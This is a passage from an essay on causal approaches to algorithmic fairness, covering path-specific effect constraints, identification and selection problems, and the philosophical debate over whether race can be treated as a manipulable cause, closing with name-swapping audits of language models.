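Barring influence through a mediator can reduce a model's accuracy. On the Adult income data, Nabi and Shpitser barred both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. The combined effect was 3.16 on the odds scale, and constraining it to about 1 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping sex as an input kept accuracy at 82% but did not remove the discrimination as they define it.

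Part of that loss presumably comes from how the method treats new people. Their data come from the unfair world, so Nabi and Shpitser average over the variables whose distribution the constraint may have changed. For the Adult data, they predict from sex, age and nationality and ignore the person's own education, occupation and working hours. In the construction example, the same procedure would replace an applicant's own strength score with an average for her gender, which is hard to defend in a method meant to preserve fair reasons for a decision.

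Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, keep the individual's features. They take the best unconstrained prediction for each person and adjust it by

(unfair effect) × D / (variance of D),

where D measures how strongly a change to that person's prediction would change the average unfair effect. In one of their examples, a feature x is spread evenly between −2 and 2 and tends to be higher in group 1, and the unconstrained prediction is 0.75 higher for group 1 at every x. Here the entire effect of group counts as unfair. Predicting for everyone as if they were in group 0 would add about 0.28 to the mean squared error. The optimal adjustment adds only 0.10, because it saves its largest changes for people whose x is rare in their group.

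Under the optimal adjustment, though, group 1's prediction is still 0.22 higher than group 0's at x = 0, and 0.52 lower at x = 2 or x = −2. The average effect is zero, as the constraint requires, but almost everyone's prediction would change if they belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues had rejected average-only rules for this reason. *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (2026) studies the limits of regulating averages and points out that Nabi and Shpitser's path constraints also apply to averages. An auditor can look for such masking by testing whether the effect differs between kinds of people.

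A constraint on the unfair paths can also distort the accepted ones. Suppose members of group 1 have 2 more prior convictions on average than members of group 0, and a risk score adds 1 point per conviction and 3 points for belonging to group 1. The groups' average scores then differ by 5 points, 2 through convictions and 3 through the direct effect of group. In a linear model, removing the direct effect under Nabi and Shpitser's method amounts to dropping the group variable and refitting. If the groups are equally large and convictions have a variance of 1 within each, the refitted model adds 1.75 points per conviction, because convictions now partly act as a proxy for group. The gap through convictions grows from 2 points to 3.5, which means half of the direct effect has moved onto the accepted path.

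Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, rule this out by adding the requirement that an accepted path have the same strength in the predictor as in the data. Their method also covers continuous attributes such as age, for which comparing every pair of values is impractical. It uses derivatives, which measure how much one variable changes with a small change in another. The product of the derivatives along a barred path must be zero, and each derivative along an accepted path must equal its counterpart in the data. Sometimes no predictor can meet both requirements. The paper gives the exact condition under which one can, and its algorithm lets the analyst trade one requirement against the other when none can.

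Other recent work tries to do without a full causal graph. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) covers cases such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau that train a loan model together but cannot pool their records. A statistical screen flags features that seem to respond to the protected attribute, and a written policy sorts them into permitted mediators and barred proxies. On credit, healthcare and criminal-justice data, up to 98% fewer decisions flipped when the protected attribute changed than with strong baselines, while accuracy held steady or improved. But the training penalises any change in a prediction when the permitted mediators change, so it probably weakens the accepted paths as well. Wasif and colleagues say the method enforces a policy but does not decide what the policy should be.

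### When the data cannot separate the paths

All of these methods that constrain a path-specific effect need that effect to be identified, and a hidden common cause can prevent this. In the construction example, suppose family wealth affects both how many children applicants have and how the firm scores them, but nobody recorded it. Because gender and wealth both influence the number of children, men and women with the same number of children will tend to differ in wealth. Comparing them mixes the direct effect of gender with the effect of wealth, so the natural direct effect is not identified. The full unfair effect is still identified, because the number of children changes along with gender and estimating the effect doesn't require comparing men and women with the same number of children.

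An effect can also be unidentified even when no common cause is hidden. Suppose the firm accepted the −2 effect of children on the score through strength and wanted to remove only the direct −3 effect. Isolating the direct effect would require the same applicant to have two children when the firm scores her and one child when she takes the strength test. Nabi and Benkeser call a variable like the number of children here a "recanting witness". No data show anyone in that state, so the analyst can separate the two effects only by assuming more about the equations.

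Nabi and Shpitser suggest three remedies:

- Measure the hidden cause, or find a good stand-in for it.
- Constrain a wider bundle of paths whose combined effect is identified. This works only if the paths push in the same direction. If the firm took 5 points off women directly and gave them 5 back through the number of children, the bundle would show no effect and the direct penalty would remain.
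- Compute a range for the effect. In 2018 such bounds existed for the natural direct effect with a discrete mediator, but not in general. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) proposes a framework of this kind for harm along particular paths.

They reject a fourth option from earlier work, deleting arrows from the graph until the effect is identified. They call this "redefining success", because a predictor that is fair in a graph the analyst believes to be false does not guarantee fairness to real applicants.

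Selection causes a different problem, because the COMPAS records cover only people facing trial. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are likely to offend. Police arrest all of them, along with half of the others in group 1 and none of the others in group 0. Among those arrested, everyone in group 0 is likely to offend, but only two-thirds of group 1 are. An analyst with only the arrest data would conclude that belonging to group 1 makes people less likely to offend, though group has no effect on conduct. A constraint that forced this apparent effect to zero would raise the risk scores of the group that police arrest too readily. The analyst needs data on people whom police did not arrest, or an assumption about how police chose whom to arrest, because more arrest records would be selected in the same way.

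Silva agrees that selection is extremely important, and discusses an example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022). Some law school applicants have a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who still get good enough grades to apply are probably exceptional, but a model that ignores this selection could treat them as average applicants with a disability. Silva replies that the model can assume that nobody would have scored lower without the disability. Then, of two applicants with the same score, the one with the disability never ranks below the other. The assumption doesn't determine how far apart the two should be, which depends on what the applicant with the disability would have scored without it.

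## Can race be treated as a cause that is changed?

Both counterfactual fairness and the path-specific methods put race or sex in a causal graph and then change its value. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that nobody can do this with an attribute. For Holland, a cause is something a person could have been exposed to or not, such as a pill. The pill's effect is the difference between a patient's outcome with it and the same patient's outcome without it. But the same person could not have been assigned a different race. "An attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment", Holland wrote, so in his view a claim that race caused an outcome is at most a claim about association.

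Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a second problem that statisticians raise, timing. If race is a treatment, people receive it at birth, and their schooling, work history and way of speaking all come later. An analyst who compares Black and white applicants with equal schooling therefore holds fixed something that the treatment influenced.

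### Ways around the problem

One answer is that race can be a cause even if changing it is impossible in practice. Glymour and Glymour, in *Race and Sex Are Causes* (2014), defend race as a cause, and Kusner and colleagues let a model set race to another value. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that no ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, yet it is clear what that trial would look like. It is harder to say what the trial would be for race. Altering a fetus's genes so that the child grows up as a member of another race would change so much that the adult might never apply for the job. Even if that experiment made sense, it would not answer the court's question about what this employer would have done.

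Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose changing the decision-maker's perception instead. The employer takes the place of the patient, and the treatment is the applicant's race as the employer perceives it. A researcher can change that perception by changing the name on a résumé, and the applicant's schooling now comes before the treatment. Audit studies use this approach. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

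In Greiner and Rubin's approach, the moment of perception determines what an analyst may control for. In a 2015 case about traffic stops by a North Carolina sheriff's office, the judge faulted an expert for not accounting for factors such as drivers' attitude to the police. Under this approach, the analyst should leave these out, because the officer had already seen the driver, and the driver's perceived race may have influenced both the encounter and the officer's record of it. The approach also excludes from the measured effect of race everything that happened to people before the encounter. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

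However, perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal graph. Weinberger notes that how an employer perceives an applicant's race today does not affect the qualifications the applicant already has.

Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes name, dialect and neighbourhood, and suggest changing one stick at a time. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this assumes the rest of the bundle works as before when one stick changes. Weinberger objects that it doesn't explain how researchers choose the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan wanted names from which an employer would infer the applicant's race, so they left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names but were not perceived that way by the people they surveyed.

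Kilbertus and colleagues' interventions on proxies, such as the name itself, also avoid changing race, but race remains a cause in their graph.

### What "race alone" would be

Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist at Yale, thinks this debate is about the wrong problem. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the Black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a shop worker gives him a newspaper for free. People can evidently get around the practical limits on changing race. Her objection is to the idea that such a change isolates race, and it starts from constructivism, the view that social practices and meanings make racial categories. The argument runs as follows:

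1. To measure the effect of race alone, a researcher needs two candidates who are identical except for race.
2. If constructivism is true, race is not a trait like freckles. It is a system of social relations and meanings that grew out of slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law.
3. That system shapes people's other characteristics and what those characteristics mean to others. No two people, real or imagined, can therefore be identical except for race.
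4. A researcher could try to remove every such difference, but would then be left with skin colour or some other sign of race. On the constructivist view, the sign is not race.

The third step is easiest to see in the design of a résumé audit. Suppose both résumés list a high-school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left large differences in average school quality between Black and white neighbourhoods, so an employer may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could give the Black candidate a diploma from a well-known, mainly white school, but that might suggest something unusual about him or her. An integrated school might seem neutral, but the city may have hardly any. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can make and defend such choices, but says they need sociological knowledge and moral judgment to do so.

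She compares trying to isolate race to asking how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects a country. To isolate "Germanness", one would have to strip away history, institutions, language and culture, and it is hard to see what would remain. One can still explain why the two countries differ by describing what each consists of. Switching to perceived race doesn't satisfy her, because she thinks race can't be isolated in an employer's mind either, since employers do not first see a neutral candidate and then add a race.

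### Why freckles are different

Kohler-Hausmann argues that even if an experiment isolated a reaction to skin colour as a bare physical feature, the result would not explain why the law should address that reaction. An employer who dislikes freckles is unfair, but people don't amend constitutions to prevent that kind of unfairness. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) makes the same point using names: researchers compare employers' responses to Greg and Jamal, not Katie and Claire, although an employer who consistently preferred Claires would be at least as irrational.

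Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts, such as brutality, that both describe an action and judge it. Calling something racial discrimination requires an account of what the racial categories are in a society and a moral theory of how people should be treated given those categories.

Kohler-Hausmann imagines an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement when they approach. A visiting anthropologist could establish that people step aside for capes and still not know whether this was debasement or a convenient way to share a narrow pavement. To find out, the anthropologist would need to learn what being Royal consists of. Kohler-Hausmann calls this a constitutive explanation. Another example is saying that a glass broke because it was fragile, which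 refers to the structure of the glass and not to the spoon that struck it.

In her view, audit studies can still be evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that Black and white applicants with these credentials should get the same response. This moral assumption is easier to notice when people disagree about it. Suppose a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts, and employers prefer the woman. Whether this is sex discrimination depends on what one thinks employers may fairly expect applicants to wear.

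Kohler-Hausmann acknowledges that she supplies neither the account of the categories nor the moral theory, so a court could not use her definition as a test without adding both. She also accepts that in the newspaper case, Murphy would have had to pay if he had not worn the make-up, but she denies that this counterfactual is what makes it discrimination. Her denial is easier to defend than the claim that no coherent comparison exists, and the freckles example supports it well.

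### Arrows that may not be causal

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), the philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied the argument to the causal graphs used in algorithmic fairness. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues explain it in terms of modularity, the requirement that an analyst be able to intervene on each variable in a graph separately. An arrow from "red" to "crimson" would violate this requirement. Crimson is a kind of red, not an effect of being red, so nobody can turn a crimson object blue and keep it crimson.

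If a mediator partly constitutes race or sex, the arrow from race or sex to that mediator has the same problem. In the Berkeley case, suppose that expectations about which subjects suit women are part of what being a woman means in that society. The arrow from gender to department choice would then not represent a causal influence, so a path-specific method would have no causal path there to allow or prohibit.

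But men and women do apply to the same departments, whereas nothing is both blue and crimson. The parallel works only if the same choice means something different when a man makes it. In an example of this kind from Mossé and colleagues, an applicant's race changes from Black to white but "Howard University", a historically Black institution, stays on the résumé, where it now has a different social meaning. Such a change in meaning is plausible for Howard but less so for, say, a typing speed, so the objection has to be defended separately for each mediator.

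Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) raises a different problem for path-specific methods. Jamal, a Black student at a mainly Black high school, has a grade average of 3.7. To check whether an employer treated him fairly, the method needs his white counterpart, Greg, and there are several candidates:

- Greg at the same school with the same 3.7
- Greg at the same school with 3.9, which adds the average gap between Black and white students there
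- Greg at a mainly white school nearby with 3.82, which adjusts for the nationwide gap

Each gap is equally factual, so the facts do not determine which Greg to use. A path-specific method can express part of the choice, since moving Greg to another school means counting the effect of race on schooling as unfair, but a person still has to make the choice. The essay concludes that people judge outcomes first and draw the causal graph to match, and it asks what the causal reasoning adds in that case.

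The Berkeley figures suggest an answer. Breaking them down by department shifted attention from the admissions committees to what had happened to women earlier, which a moral view about the overall gap could not have done. Phenomenal World says that causal thinking can inform such moral judgments, but expresses doubt that they rest on it.

### Complexity and signals

Silva replies to Kohler-Hausmann that race can be a cause even if it is a complex web of social relations. This counters part of her argument. She often stresses how much race shapes, from prenatal care to housing, but a cause can have many effects, and a graph can show them as mediators. The reply does not address her claim that some of these things are part of race, which does not depend on complexity. Red and crimson are very simple variables, but an arrow between them would still not be causal, because crimson is a shade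 of red.

Weinberger accepts that race may be socially constructed but argues that an experiment can change only the signs of race without reducing race to those signs. Similarly, people pay more for an authentic painting because of social conventions about art. A researcher cannot turn a forgery into an original to measure this effect, but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. This changes only the listing, which is distinct from the painting's authenticity.

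In what Weinberger calls "signal manipulation", the researcher leaves the category C alone and changes S, a signal that reliably tracks it, from the value S would have if C were c to the value it would have if C were c′. In a résumé audit, the applicant's race stays the same and the name changes to one the applicant might plausibly have had as a member of the other race. On Kohler-Hausmann's island, one could give a commoner a cape and stick and see who steps aside. This would show whether people treat the two groups differently on pavements, but not why Royals have their status.

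The idea also covers studies in which nobody's apparent race changes. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot identify a driver's race in the dark. If so, a larger disparity by day would be evidence that officers were using race to decide whom to stop.

Weinberger concedes that the method fails when there are too many signals. Academics restaged the first US presidential debate of 2016 with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, keeping the original words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This could mean that Clinton had not suffered from bias, or that the production should have changed the smiling too, because audiences read a man's smile differently. If nearly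 every gesture has to change along with gender, a separate effect of gender no longer has a clear meaning. Weinberger also says that choosing which signals to vary requires normative assumptions. The remaining disagreement with Kohler-Hausmann is mostly about settings with few signals, such as the résumé.

### What a name brings to mind

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question whether even a résumé is so simple. They cite studies in which distinctively Black names prompted beliefs about income and criminal records, and one in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. They argue that perceiving someone's race means seeing the whole situation through a set of such associations.

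They apply this to prosecutors deciding whether to charge someone. The usual formula for the effect of perceived race is

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where Y is the charging decision, D is the race the prosecutor perceives (b for Black, w for white) and X is the rest of the file. Suppose both files show no prior arrests. A prosecutor who believes that Black people run a higher risk of arrest will find the clean record surprising for the Black arrestee and ordinary for the white one. The files match in one respect and, because of that, differ in another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore replace X with a variable for the record of a person of a particular race. They also refuse to call this an interaction between race and record, which they think would be like saying that readers of the word "effect" respond to "e" interacting with "ffect".

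This denies a premise that Greiner and Rubin need, that a researcher can vary perceived race while holding constant everything else the decision-maker perceives. It also implies that an analyst who adjusts for beliefs about income removes part of what it is to perceive race. That adjustment may be sensible, but its justification is a moral view about which differences ought to matter. For example, if it is permissible for prosecutors to take discriminatory policing into account when they read an arrest record, then charging white arrestees at a higher rate than others with the same number of arrests is not evidence of discrimination against white arrestees.

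The psychological evidence does not undermine the experiments, because randomly swapping names still measures the swap's full effect, including any change in how employers read the rest of the résumé. A randomised test can also detect such a change. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, better résumés raised callbacks more for white names than for Black ones. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not consider such tests impossible or misguided, but they deny that the result counts as an amount of discrimination until someone specifies what fair treatment would be.

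### Two models instead of one

Mossé and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that names and schooling may be part of race, but they deny that race and its parts must appear in the same causal graph. They use a detailed model with variables such as names, schools and ancestry, and a simpler model in which race affects callbacks. An "alignment" maps combinations of these details to races. Each model can then be modular on its own, and the link between them is explicitly non-causal.

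They borrow an example of a bird that has learned to peck at red things. One can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Both are correct if every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the pecking. Mossé and colleagues call this match between the levels causal consistency. If it holds for race and for the résumé, then

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂)),

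where the two résumés differ only in name. The audit then measures an effect of race itself.

Whether the match holds is largely an empirical question, and Mossé and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it does, even roughly. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing "Harvard" to "Howard" can both shift an applicant's most likely race. Suppose the first change lowers the callback rate by 3 percentage points and the second by 8. Race then has no single effect in the simple model, and an analyst who wants one number must decide how to weight the two. Mossé and colleagues say this requires a view about why discrimination matters. They have therefore answered the objection that race cannot appear in a causal model, but they leave open which comparison to make, as Kohler-Hausmann did.

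They also offer a causal reading of Kohler-Hausmann's constitutive explanations. Suppose a girl is not allowed to watch a violent television series "because she is a child". One can ask two counterfactual questions: whether she would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, and whether she would be if the norms of childhood were different. Applied to race, the second question is whether someone would have been treated worse if race itself had been constituted differently. This seems close to what Kohler-Hausmann wants to know, though it would be far harder to test than the effect of changing a name.

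### The same numbers, read differently

The dispute makes a practical difference in Gao and colleagues' name-swapping audit of language models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the white names by 2.12 percentage points, while some later models favoured the Black names by up to 3.01 points.

Everyone in this debate can accept that swapping the names caused these gaps. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, the language model would be the decision-maker and the gaps would be effects of perceived race. On Weinberger's, they would be effects of race in this narrow setting, provided that the names signal race reliably and nothing else in the profile reveals it. Weinberger admits that manipulating signals cannot separate race from class, so this approach could not show how much of the response was to class. Mossé and colleagues would want to know whether other changes that signal race, such as a different university,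 affect the decisions by a similar amount. They would also not take a gap of zero as proof that a model doesn't discriminate, since swapping names is only one of the comparisons that might matter.

Kohler-Hausmann could accept the 2.12-point gap as evidence of discrimination, on the widely shared view that these candidates deserve the same response. The 3.01-point gap in favour of Black names is harder to judge. Under the courts' test of changing one thing at a time, a gap in either direction is the same kind of wrong. On her account, whether this gap is wrong depends on whether equal credentials should earn an equal response when candidates may have faced unequal obstacles in getting them, and the audit has no data on that.
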